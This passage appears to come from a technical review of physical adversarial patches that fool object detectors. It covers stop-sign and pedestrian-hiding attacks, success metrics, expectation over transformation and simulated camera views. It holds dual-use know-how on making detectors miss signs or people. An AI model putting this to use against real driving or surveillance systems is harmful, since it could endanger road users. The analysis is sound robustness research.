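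The hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m and in 70% at 10 to 15 m, averaged over the four angles. The appearing attack worked best at close range. On the cloudy day it succeeded in over 98% of frames at every angle from 5 to 10 m, but between 10 and 15 m it stayed above 70% only up to 45 degrees. On the sunny day it weakened rapidly beyond 15 m, which the researchers attributed to reflections. The same contrast appeared when they filmed from a car driving past at 6 and 30 km/h.

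As a stop sign gets farther from the camera, it covers fewer pixels and loses detail and contrast, which leaves less evidence that it is there. This can help a hiding attack, which only has to push the sign's score below the detection threshold. It makes an appearing attack harder, because the poster has to supply all the evidence for a sign that does not exist, and it loses detail with distance just as a real sign would.

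Zhao and colleagues attribute the hiding result to the detector working better at close range. Readers can test this explanation using their appendix, which gives YOLOv3's detection rates for the same stop sign without patches. Head-on, YOLOv3 found the plain sign in every frame up to 20 m and in 93% of frames from 20 to 25 m. At 60 degrees, the rate from 20 to 25 m fell to 72%. The table combines these rates with the hiding results.

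| | 10 to 15 m, all angles | 20 to 25 m, all angles | Head-on, all distances | 60 degrees, all distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed with patches | 70% | 89% | 60% | 83% |
| Missed without patches | 0.5% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Attack gain | 69.5 points | 73.8 points | 58.3 points | 73.8 points |
| Share of otherwise detected frames hidden | 70% | 87% | 59% | 81% |

The advantage of distance shrinks from 19 points to about 4 when measured by attack gain, and the advantage of a wide angle shrinks from 23 points to about 15. The smaller drop for angle fits the researchers' view that the detector's weakness is not the main reason for the wide-angle advantage. However, the patches still do much better far away than close up when measured by the share of otherwise detected frames. The only conclusion both measures support is that the patches were no weaker at 20 to 25 m than at 10 to 15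 m.

A detection rate doesn't include the detector's confidence in each detection. YOLOv3 may detect a nearby sign with a confidence of 0.99 and a distant one with 0.55. Both count as detected, but a patch has to lower the distant sign's score much less to bring it below the threshold. The unpatched sign's confidence scores at each distance would show whether the distant sign was easier to hide for this reason.

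Patches that hide people often behave the opposite way. The T-shirt patches of Tan and colleagues stopped working at 8 to 10 m, where a person is still so easy to detect that a weakening detector cannot help the attacker. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, YOLOv5 detected every empty-handed person at distances up to 28 m, although Tan and colleagues attacked the older YOLOv2. The camera probably stopped resolving the T-shirt pattern long before the person became hard to detect, whereas the stop sign patches still worked at the distance where the sign itself was becoming hard to detect.

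Neither explanation accounts for the results from the sheet that Cheng and colleagues tested. Its ASR rose from 39% at 5 m to 98% at 15 m. The detector missed nobody without the sheet, and moving away cannot have added detail to the pattern. The pattern probably suited middle distances better than near ones. A hiding attack's ASR can therefore rise with distance because of either the detector or the pattern, and a test without the patch is needed to begin to tell which.

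### What counts as a missed person

Many studies report mean average precision (mAP) instead of ASR. To calculate it, researchers match the detector's boxes to the real objects and count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed objects, or false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found:

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

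Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all object classes.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* argues that both mAP and ASR overstate the danger of patches. Suppose a patch makes the detector draw three boxes on one pedestrian, around the head, the trunk and the legs, each with an IoU of 0.4. None reaches the 0.5 threshold, so all three boxes count as false positives and the person counts as missed. Average precision is zero and the ASR is 100%, but a car that receives three boxes marked "person" would presumably still brake. A single box around the upper body can have the same effect on the scores. The paper shows photographs in which mAP fell almost to zero although the detector had put at least one box on every person.

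Its alternative is the practical attack success rate (PASR). The detector first processes the image without a patch, and its boxes $b_1, b_2, \dots$ serve as the true positions. If $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are the boxes it returns with the patch, person $i$ counts as hidden only if none of them touches the true box:

$$A(b_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(b_i,d_j)=0 \text{ for every } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

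PASR is the share of images in which the patch hides at least one person, counting only images where the detector initially found someone. The paper's own patches reached a PASR of at most 52% on detectors they were not made for and 54% on unfamiliar sets of images.

Results from Cheng and colleagues, who printed patterns on clothing, show how much the IoU threshold can matter. They recalculated the ASR, averaged over distance, with lower thresholds.

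| Detector | IoU threshold 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 76% | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| Deformable DETR | 71% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| RetinaNet | 73% | 72% | 70% | 67% |

The YOLOv5 pattern contained small shapes that looked vaguely like people, and the detector drew boxes around them even when it missed the wearer. At a low threshold, such a box counts as finding the person. The patterns for the other two detectors looked more like teddy bear noses and doughnuts, and their rates hardly changed, so the overstatement is large for some patterns and negligible for others. Whether a box around one of these shapes is a success for the attacker depends on the system. A car might brake for it, while a program that tracks a person's movements might not recognise it as the same person.

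The choice of measure matters especially when a patch is optimised to move boxes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes TriPatch, whose loss rewards both low confidence and boxes that fit the person badly. The patch lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 100% to 0.89% on a set of pedestrian photographs. That figure alone does not show how many people the detector missed and how many it found but boxed badly.

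PASR uses a strict test for whether a person is hidden, but it counts an attack on an image as successful if even one person is. If a patch hid each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the PASR would be 20% for images of one person and 67% for images of five. In a dense crowd, PASR can instead understate the patch's effect, because a neighbour's box may overlap a hidden person and count as a detection. Partial boxes are also not always harmless. A car that judged distance from box height would place a pedestrian with a half-height box about twice as far away.

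### Test ranges that count as robust

The word "robust" is used for very different ranges. The table compares four physical tests. To account for patch size, the last column gives the patch's apparent width at the nearest and farthest test distances, seen head-on through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Study | Patch | Distances | Angles | Apparent width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | 24 cm, worn by a person | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0 and 30 degrees to either side | 480 to 160 pixels |
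| Tan and colleagues | 30 cm, on a T-shirt | 2 to 10 m | 0 to 180 degrees, at 2 m | 150 to 30 pixels |
| Cheng and colleagues | 50 cm wide sheet | 3.5 to 41 m | No angle test | 143 to 12 pixels |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60 cm poster | 5 to 25 m | 0 to 60 degrees | 120 to 24 pixels |

TriPatch looked larger at its farthest test distance than any of the other patches did at their nearest. It was strongest at 1 to 1.5 m, and 1.5 m was the farthest distance tested, so the results do not show where the attack fades. The paper nevertheless treats 1.5 m as long range for a surveillance camera and concludes that the patch withstands changes of distance. With only 20 trials per position, an ASR of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%, so modest differences between positions could be due to chance.

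Zhao and colleagues compared their attack's range with that of ShapeShifter, an earlier attack on stop signs that worked up to 12 m away and 15 degrees off-centre. Their own worked up to 25 m and 60 degrees, which they describe as improvements of 52% and 75%. They calculated both percentages by dividing the difference by the new figure, so 52% is how they report a distance that more than doubled.

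Even two tests over the same distances may not be comparable. With the camera moving between 1 and 25 m from a stop sign on its pole, patches made by Zhao and colleagues hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. Without the pole, the rates rose to 100% indoors and 76.6% outdoors. The researchers believe that a detector partly relies on a sign's usual surroundings, so a sign without its pole in a laboratory is easier to hide than one beside a road.

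Shared image collections make comparisons easier. Yuan and Zhang discuss two, APRICOT and REAP. APRICOT contains over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in everyday scenes. REAP inserts patches into real driving images and adjusts the patches to fit the scene's geometry and lighting. Both use real surroundings, but each image has a single camera position, so neither can be used to measure how one patch performs as a camera moves around it. Driving simulators allow this movement, but their scenes are artificial.

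### Testing one patch in a reconstructed scene

Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene to combine real surroundings with free camera movement. It uses a technique called Gaussian splatting to turn ordinary photographs of a scene, taken from many sides, into a three-dimensional model. The model consists of many small, soft-edged blobs, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. A computer can then render the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.

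AdvScene next chooses one view, the anchor view, and makes a patch for it with an existing attack method. It then has to attach this flat pattern to the model. Recolouring the blobs already on the object's surface would keep the patch in the right place, but those blobs may be too coarse to reproduce its fine texture. New blobs can reproduce the texture, but a single view isn't enough to determine whether they lie on the surface or float in front of it. AdvScene therefore uses both, changing only the colour and opacity of the old blobs and letting the new ones also change size and move slightly.

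The main loss compares the rendered image $I$ with the anchor photograph $I^\star$ that contains the patch, at every pixel $p$ where the mask $M$ marks the patch:

$$L_{\text{patch}}=\frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\lVert I(p)-I^\star(p)\rVert_1}{\sum_p M(p)}$$

A second term penalises changes to the rest of the anchor view, and further terms penalise changes outside the patch in views from other directions. To stop the patch from floating, the program fits a plane to the object's surface, places the new blobs on it and limits how far they may drift. The pattern then stays fixed while the virtual camera moves.

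Yuan and Zhang checked this against the printed patches on seven real objects described earlier. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the model from the same place. They also tried the usual shortcut, which warps the flat patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it onto a rendered image of the clean scene. The table gives the ASR for each.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
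|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15 degrees | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15 to 45 degrees | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45 degrees | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15 degrees | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15 to 45 degrees | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45 degrees | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15 degrees | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
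| Over 3 m | 15 to 45 degrees | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Pasting's largest error is for close views beyond 45 degrees, where it predicted success in 59.85% of cases but the real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch keeps too much of its front-facing appearance. AdvScene predicted 0.00% for these views. It also predicted the high success rate beyond 45 degrees at 1 to 3 m, so the 0.00% is probably not just a result of its model looking bad from the side, even though only the anchor view shows the patch. Pasting was off by only 11 points at that distance and angle, so it does not fail at every steep angle.

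Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference between the predicted and the real ASR. Across all photographs, agreement is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasting. Both figures overstate accuracy because an overestimate in one bin cancels an underestimate in another. The average error across the eight bins, weighted equally, is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19 for pasting. Even within a bin, the predicted and real rates can match when the attack succeeds from different camera positions.

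Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated the attack success rate by 17 percentage points in one distance bin and 15 in the other, and pasting came closer to the photographs in both. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the model or the camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, so they restrict their main conclusions to near and middle distances. The comparison with photographs also used only an image classifier and attacks aimed at one chosen label, so it did not test whether AdvScene predicts when a detector will miss an object.

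Yuan and Zhang then applied the system to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving data. They varied the nine viewing parameters one at a time, using 91 values per parameter and three slightly different versions of each value, for 2,457 views per scene. The patch normally covered 20% of the object. Because only one parameter changed at a time, the results do not cover combinations such as a distant view from the side.

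In the CO3D scenes, attacks meant to cause a particular wrong label worked best near the anchor view and weakened sharply as the camera moved away. Hiding attacks and attacks meant to cause any wrong label worked over a wider range. Larger patches had higher success rates but also weakened at unfavourable distances and angles. Round and square patches worked over similar ranges of distance and angle.

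In the Waymo scenes, Yuan and Zhang tested hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The attack gain fell faster than in CO3D as the view changed, often more so in one direction than in the other. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way may show the sign at a steeper angle, while moving it the other way shows the sign more from the front. The two detectors also had different envelopes for the same scenes, so similar results in the anchor view did not guarantee similar results in other views.

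The driving results are less certain than those for CO3D. Signs are usually more than 3 m from the car, and AdvScene overestimated the ASR at that range in its own validation. The sweeps give distance as a multiple of the anchor distance, so their results do not convert directly to metres. The direction of the effects is probably more reliable than their size. The simulations leave out weather, motion blur and glare, and test a detector without the radar or laser sensors that a car may also have.

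## Training over random views and simulating the camera

AdvScene moves a virtual camera around a finished patch to find out where it works. Researchers can also use simulated views while they are still optimising the pattern, testing it at many random sizes and angles and adjusting it until it does well on average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues called this method expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). How well EOT works depends largely on whether the random views resemble the images a real camera will take.

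### Averaging over random views

Write $A(p,x,t)$ for a photograph $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in, where the random transformation $t$ sets the patch's size, angle, position and colours. EOT looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[L\big(f_\theta(A(p,x,t))\big)\big]$$

$X$ is a collection of photographs and $T$ is the distribution of transformations, which the attacker chooses. Athalye and colleagues also limited how different the altered object could look from the original, on average over the random views. Patch makers often drop this limit because a patch does not have to look like anything in particular.

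Nobody can compute the average loss over every possible view, so each update step estimates it from a few random ones. A step with eight views, for example, applies eight random transformations to the current patch, then adjusts its pixels by gradient descent to lower the average of the eight losses. The next step draws new views.

To trace the loss back to the patch, the program needs to know how the transformation mixed the patch's pixels. Athalye and colleagues point out that, for any one pose, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels from the pattern plus a constant. If $q$ is the transformed patch, then

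$$q=M_t\,p+b_t,\qquad \nabla_p L=M_t^{\top}\,\nabla_q L$$

where the matrix $M_t$ holds the weights. Suppose a pattern 120 pixels wide appears only 12 pixels wide in a distant view. Each pixel in the image is then the average of a block of 10 by 10 patch pixels, and the update from that view changes all 100 of them by the same amount. A distant view can therefore adjust the overall colour of a block but not the texture inside it. Only closer views affect the texture.

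Attackers usually vary size, rotation, perspective, brightness and noise. In their test with flat images, Athalye and colleagues varied the size from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original and the rotation by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, along with position, brightness and noise. They altered each of 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would give it a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested it under 1,000 new random transformations. The classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average.

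They then printed solid objects in colour. In 100 photographs taken from many sides, the classifier labelled a printed turtle a rifle 82 times, gave it some other wrong label 16 times and recognised a turtle twice. It labelled a baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs.

These objects worked from many directions, but they are weaker evidence about distance. The simulated camera could view the turtle from any side, but its distance varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, so the turtle's apparent size changed by about 20%. The apparent size of a patch changes by a factor of ten between 4 m and 40 m.

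Athalye and colleagues found that widening the range of transformations in $T$ generally requires a more conspicuous change to the object, and they give no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. If the range is too wide, no pattern works. For example, if the transformation replaced every pixel with a random value, the pattern would have no influence on the image.

### Stop signs that fooled detectors

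Within a year of the Illinois group's second paper on stop signs, two teams had used this kind of averaging to fool detectors with printed signs. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. Such a detector may propose several overlapping regions for the same sign, so they averaged the loss over all the proposed regions as well as over random positions, rotations and sizes. The step that removes duplicate regions has no usable gradient, so they ran the proposal stage first and treated its regions as fixed for the rest of the update.

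They changed only the red part of the sign. They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 m and angles of up to 60 degrees. The detector labelled one sign "person" in 13 of the 15 photographs (87%) and detected nothing in another, so it failed to report a stop sign in 14 of the 15 (93%).

Eight of the 15 camera positions were within about 3 m of the sign, and beyond 6 m the camera faced it head-on. Chen and colleagues tested 60 degrees only from 1.5 m, where the detector recognised all three of their most conspicuous signs. They attribute this to the optimisation, which had not simulated the distortion of a sideways view. But two of the three signs fooled the detector at 45 degrees, so a pattern can apparently tolerate some foreshortening that the optimisation did not simulate.

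Results for another sign, designed to be detected as a sports ball, changed with distance. The detector labeled it a sports ball in all five photographs taken from 6 m or farther, but a cake in eight of the ten taken from closer. The detector failed to recognize it as a sign at almost every distance, but gave the intended label over only part of the range.

Visibility mattered too. When the team kept the "person" sign closer to its normal colour, its success rate fell from 87% to 13%.

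Chen and colleagues also drove slowly towards the signs from about 60 m away, with a real stop sign next to each as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame, but it identified an altered sign as a stop sign in only one of 1,217 frames. It missed the altered sign entirely in most of the others, and it labelled the "person" sign a person in 47% of frames. The patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. They failed in every photograph on some, although the "person" sign fooled a few models most of the time.

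In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked the YOLOv2 detector. Lu and colleagues had found in 2017 that signs made earlier by members of this team did not fool detectors. Those signs were designed to fool classifiers, which were given images where the sign filled most of the frame and hardly changed position. YOLOv2 divides the scene into cells, and a sign passes from one cell to another as it moves through the frame. The team therefore added random changes of size, position and perspective to its earlier method, and set it to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any cell.

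At distances of up to 9 m, YOLOv2 missed a stop sign covered by the resulting poster in 85.6% of indoor video frames and 72.5% of outdoor ones. Stickers covering only part of a real sign worked in 85% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed for, in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones.

Zhao and colleagues considered the range of both attacks too short, because a car has to recognise a sign from at least its braking distance, which they give as 20 m at 60 km/h. They attributed the short range to the attacks' method, which was mainly to add more image transformations.

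### When the sampled views are unrealistic

EOT can lower the average loss in simulation and still produce a patch that fails outdoors. One cause is that the simulated views do not look like real photographs. The other is that near and far views may require different patterns, in which case minimising the average loss may produce a compromise that works well at neither distance. Even a perfect simulation would not remove this conflict, so the two problems need different remedies.

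Researchers disagreed early on about how to make the views realistic. The method behind the 2017 stop signs used real photographs of the object from several distances and angles. Athalye and colleagues objected that photographing and preparing every object takes a lot of work and does not extend easily to solid shapes. Eykholt and colleagues replied that purely artificial transformations can miss subtle physical effects, though they relied on artificial changes of size, position and perspective when they began attacking detectors. To make the backgrounds realistic as well, Zhao and colleagues searched the internet for places where stop signs normally appear and pasted the altered sign into those.

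Cheng and colleagues fitted a model of the air and the camera to real photographs, which let them simulate as many distant views as they needed. The usual alternative, shrinking the patch in proportion to the person and pasting it in, gets the size right but leaves out how the air and the camera change the colours and detail.

### How the image converter works

The simulator, which Cheng and colleagues call a distant image converter, turns a close-up image into an estimate of the same scene at distance $d$. It applies haze, then blurs and shrinks the image, then imitates the camera's automatic adjustments.

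The haze step applies the equation given earlier to the red, green and blue channels separately, with a different rate of fading $\beta_i$ for each:

$$\beta_i=\frac{a}{\lambda_i^4}+\frac{b\,(0.6544\,T_u-0.6510)}{\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the wavelength of light that channel $i$ records, and $T_u$ (turbidity) measures how hazy the air is. The first term of $\beta_i$ represents scattering by air molecules and the second represents scattering by dust and moisture, while $a$ and $b$ combine the remaining constants. With standard values for air, molecules would remove only about 0.05% of the contrast over 40 m, so any visible haze at these distances must come from dust and moisture. The fitting procedure estimates how strongly these scatter light, but its estimate may also reflect colour errors unrelated to the air.

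Two blurs follow. The filter in front of the sensor spreads each point of light over a small disc, and each sensor element then averages the light over a small square. Neither blur shrinks with distance as the patch's image does. If the close-up image is $l_0$ pixels tall and the distant one should be $l_d$ pixels tall, the converter widens each blur accordingly:

$$\gamma_d=\tilde\gamma\,\frac{l_0}{l_d}$$

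where $\tilde\gamma$ is the width of the blur on the sensor. For a blur two pixels wide and an image that has to shrink tenfold, the converter blurs the full-size image over 20 pixels and then reduces it.

The order matters because a real camera blurs the light before the sensor samples it. If a patch has alternating dark and light stripes, each one pixel wide, a camera far enough away records uniform grey. A program that shrinks the image tenfold by keeping every tenth pixel would land on a dark stripe each time and produce a solid dark patch, and blurring it afterwards would not bring back the grey. Keeping only one pixel from every 10 by 10 block also distorts the optimisation, because the loss depends on that pixel alone and the update leaves the other 99 unchanged. A real camera would average the adjusted pixel with its neighbours and lose most of the change.

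The last stage consists of eight filters for brightness, saturation, sharpening, exposure, contrast, highlights and shadows, vibrance (which evens out saturation) and colour temperature. Cheng and colleagues say the converter has 15 adjustable parameters. The individual numbers they list add up to 18, but the total is 15 if each filter counts as one parameter.

To fit these parameters, the team photographed 45 printed pieces of random colour plates at seven distances from 4 to 40 m on five days and recorded the colour of the sky each day. They then used gradient descent to adjust the parameters until the converted images matched the photographs as closely as possible. They tested the converter on nine adversarial patterns to check whether it worked on a different kind of image.

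The converter's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error with plain resizing rose from about 0.11 at the shortest distance to 0.16 far away. The two methods did equally well at the shortest distance, so something else, perhaps printing or lighting, must account for the error there. Seven small neural networks, each trained for one distance, showed much the same rise in error as plain resizing. A model with many free parameters probably needs more than 45 training images, while the converter already has the physics built in.

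### The test from 3.5 to 41 metres

To make a patch, Cheng and colleagues pasted the pattern onto about 2,100 photographs of nearby pedestrians, cut out the pedestrians, converted them to a chosen distance and placed them on random backgrounds. Each batch mixed distances from 4 to 40 m. They also varied the haze, the skylight and the converter's own parameters at random, so they used EOT as well, centred on a realistic camera. The loss adds up the results over distances $d$ and images $i$:

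$$L=\sum_{d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\left(\frac{\lambda_c}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c^{\,d}_{i,k}+\frac{\lambda_u}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u^{\,d}_{i,k}\right)$$

For each of the $K$ boxes that correctly mark a person, $c$ is the detector's confidence and $u$ is the box's IoU with the true box. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ set how much each counts. $N_d$ is the number of images at distance $d$, so a distance with more images contributes more.

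The physical test against YOLOv5 used the 72 by 50 cm printed sheet described earlier. Volunteers held it at 3.5, 6, 12, 18, 24, 32 and 41 m, none of which was used in the optimisation. The team ran three trials, each with a different person in a different place, and took about 30 photographs per distance in each trial, or roughly 630 per pattern. The ASR figures are averages over the seven distances.

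A pattern made with plain resizing had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 22%. Adding the converter raised this to 65%, and techniques for reconciling near and far views, including a two-stage optimisation, brought it to 74%. Unrealistic views therefore accounted for most of the shortfall. A difference of at most 0.05 in image error went with a 43-point difference in ASR. Patterns made with two other published methods averaged 19% and 42%, and a sheet of random blocks averaged 5%.

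Chance probably does not explain the 43-point gain. The team used the converter to make two patterns from different random starting points, without the techniques for near and far views, and these scored 56% and 43% in simulation. The starting point alone can therefore change the score by 13 points, which is much less than the gain. Scores simulated with the converter were also fairly close to the physical averages. The finished pattern scored 73% in simulation and 74% outdoors, and the one made with plain resizing scored 28% and 22%.

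Two other phones gave average rates of 68% and 72%, so the result does not depend on one camera. But the loss rewards badly fitting boxes as well as low confidence, so the 74% may include some people whom the detector found but boxed poorly.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the sheet on detectors they had not used to make it. They also made a second pattern by optimising on two versions of Mask R-CNN at once, one that extracts features with ResNet, a convolutional network, and one that uses Swin, a transformer. The table gives the average ASR over the same seven distances.

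| Detector tested | Random blocks | Pattern made on YOLOv5 | Pattern made on both Mask R-CNN versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 5% | 74% (white-box) | 79% |
| Mask R-CNN with ResNet | 7% | 34% | 74% (white-box) |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin | 12% | 29% | 71% (white-box) |
| Fast R-CNN | 9% | 26% | 77% |
| RetinaNet | 19% | 34% | 87% |
| YOLOv8 | 4% | 49% | 80% |
| Deformable DETR | 6% | 63% | 75% |

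Training over a wide range of distances does not guarantee that a pattern will transfer to other models. The YOLOv5 pattern worked better on Deformable DETR, a transformer, than on YOLOv8, the model in the table most similar to YOLOv5. On RetinaNet, it beat the random sheet by only 15 points.

The pattern made on two detectors did much better, and it fooled YOLOv5 at least as often as the pattern made for that model. Optimising over several models works much like optimising over several views, since only a pattern that affects all of them can lower the average loss. Two models were apparently enough for the pattern to transfer to five others, though only one such pattern was tested.

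### Why more randomness helped in one study and hurt in another

Cheng and colleagues found that stronger random variation did not make up for a crude simulation. They tested the attack based on plain resizing. Its attack success rate was 22% at the usual strength of random colour changes and noise, 10% at three times that strength, and 8% at ten times, which was barely above the rate for random blocks.

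Yuan and Zhang seem to have found the opposite when they used AdvScene to compare four strengths of EOT. They optimised each patch from a single anchor view, placed it in reconstructed scenes from CO3D and moved the virtual camera. The attacks tried to make an image classifier output one chosen label. The table lists some of the transformations. The results are in words because the study reports them as curves.

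| EOT setting | Views per step | Size | Rotation | Colour and brightness | Effect on the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anchor view only | Fixed | None | Fixed | Almost no success in other views |
| Weak | 4 | 0.95 to 1.05 times | Up to 5° | 0.95 to 1.05 times | Slightly wider |
| Strong | 8 | 0.7 to 1.25 times | Up to 20° | 0.75 to 1.25 times | Much wider |
| Very strong | 16 | 0.6 to 1.4 times | Up to 30° | 0.65 to 1.35 times | About the same as strong |

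These settings change everything at once, including the number of views per step, so we cannot tell from them which transformations helped. Yuan and Zhang also tested groups of transformations separately. They made one patch with only geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, position and size), another with only blur, noise and image compression, and a third with only lower camera resolution and coarser colour steps. When the viewing angle changed, the geometric patch did nearly as well as full EOT, while the other two stayed close to zero in most views.

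Neither study found that random degradation alone makes a patch robust. Cheng and colleagues increased colour changes and noise, while the gain that Yuan and Zhang measured came mostly from geometry. Distance also removes fine texture from an image, whereas strong noise adds random texture, so optimising a pattern to survive noise does not prepare it for being seen from far away.

The converter's large benefit is harder to explain, since it consists of colour changes, blur and lower resolution. Part of the reason is that it was added to geometric changes. The attack based on plain resizing already varied the patch's size, whereas the blur-only and camera-only patches had no geometric variation. Yuan and Zhang similarly found, on a smaller scale, that full EOT worked over a wider range of distances than geometric changes alone, so degradation may help once geometric changes are included. The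 converter also ties the amount of blur to the distance, while ordinary EOT draws the two independently and may leave a distant patch sharp.

AdvScene renders its scenes without weather, motion blur or a camera's own processing, so training a patch to handle those effects doesn't help it there. This probably makes geometry seem more important than it would outdoors. Even the very strong setting varied the patch's size by a factor of only 2.3, compared with ten in the pedestrian study. Nobody has yet compared geometric and camera effects in a physical test over a tenfold range of distances.

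A further experiment by Yuan and Zhang supports the warning that EOT does not guarantee success outside the sampled views. They took patches optimised in one scene and placed them on the same kind of object in another, such as a different book. The success rate fell almost to the rate without a patch. Their EOT varied the view of a single scene, so the optimisation never included another background or book. The pedestrian patterns had been pasted onto many people and backgrounds during optimisation, and they worked on new people in new places.

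### Penalties for rough, unprintable or strong patterns

Attackers often add terms to the loss that concern the pattern itself. Yuan and Zhang used three by default:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{attack}}+2.5\,\mathrm{TV}(p)+0.1\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)+1.0\,\ell_2(p)$$

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises rough texture. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours far from a palette of 30 printable colours. The $\ell_2$ term keeps the pixel values from becoming extreme.

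A penalty on roughness helped only modestly at long range, although distance removes fine texture first and so should favor smoother patches. Higher TV weights slightly raised the ASR near the anchor distance and as the camera moved away, but the shape of the envelope hardly changed. The weight on $\ell_2$ made almost no difference, which suggests that a patch can be less garish without being less robust, at least in this test. By contrast, a stronger penalty on visible changes sharply reduced success for the stop signs of Chen and colleagues, though they attacked a detector and compared the whole sign with its normal appearance.

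Changing the NPS weight from 0 to 0.5 had no consistent effect either. However, AdvScene inserts the digital pattern directly into the scene without printing it, so the comparison cannot measure the benefit this penalty is meant to provide.

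## Coarse-to-fine schedules and the conflict between near and far

A coarse-to-fine schedule optimises the patch for distant views first, then for near ones. It is meant to avoid the poor compromise that can result from averaging over distances that need different patterns. Cheng and colleagues built such a schedule to hide pedestrians, and *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses one to mislead a robot arm.

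### The argument for starting far away

When Cheng and colleagues mixed all distances in every batch, they found that success at short range came at the expense of success at long range, and the other way round. They offered an explanation, which they call a conjecture. It has three premises:

1. A distant camera records only the coarse shapes of a pattern.
2. A near camera records both the coarse shapes and the fine texture.
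3. The coarse shapes that fool a detector from far away may differ from those that fool it close up.

If the premises hold, near and far views conflict only over the coarse shapes. The texture is invisible from far away, so the optimisation can change it to suit near views without making the patch less effective at a distance. It therefore makes sense to choose the coarse shapes for distant views first, and then add texture that works close up.

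The same argument can be put in symbols. Split the pattern $p$ into a coarse part $c$, which is what remains after a strong blur, and a fine part $f$, which is everything else. Then

$$L_{\text{far}}(p)\approx L_{\text{far}}(c),\qquad L_{\text{near}}(p)=L_{\text{near}}(c+f)$$

Write $g_{\text{far}}$ and $g_{\text{near}}$ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the pattern. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the near loss changes the far loss by about

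$$L_{\text{far}}(p-\eta\,g_{\text{near}})-L_{\text{far}}(p)\approx-\eta\;g_{\text{far}}\cdot g_{\text{near}}$$

The near and far losses conflict when the product $g_{\text{far}}\cdot g_{\text{near}}$ is negative, because every step that improves the pattern for near views then makes it worse for distant ones. The far loss hardly depends on $f$, so this conflict can arise only in $c$.

The first two premises follow from how cameras sample an image. The third is a claim about detectors that only experiments can settle. It is plausible for detectors such as YOLOv3, which use different outputs for large and small people.

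The conclusion also depends on an unstated fourth premise, that the fine texture can fool the detector close up even though the coarse shapes around it were chosen for another distance. If it can't, settling the coarse shapes first makes the patch fail at close range.

### Two patterns that favoured different distances

As evidence of the conflict, Cheng and colleagues cite the two patterns described earlier that differed only in their random starting point. Both were made with all distances mixed together. In digital tests, one did better at long range and the other at short range. They averaged 56% and 43%, compared with 73% for the pattern made with the full method, which includes a schedule.

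Each run ended with a pattern that worked best at one end of the distance range, which suggests that the same coarse shapes do not work at every distance. But the 73% pattern does much better on average than either of them, so their low averages are not a limit set by the detector. At least part of the problem is the search, because gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and can end in a poor solution nearby.

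Two patterns are a small sample, and they are indirect evidence because Cheng and colleagues compared success rates. The product of the near and far gradients would measure the conflict directly at each step of the optimisation.

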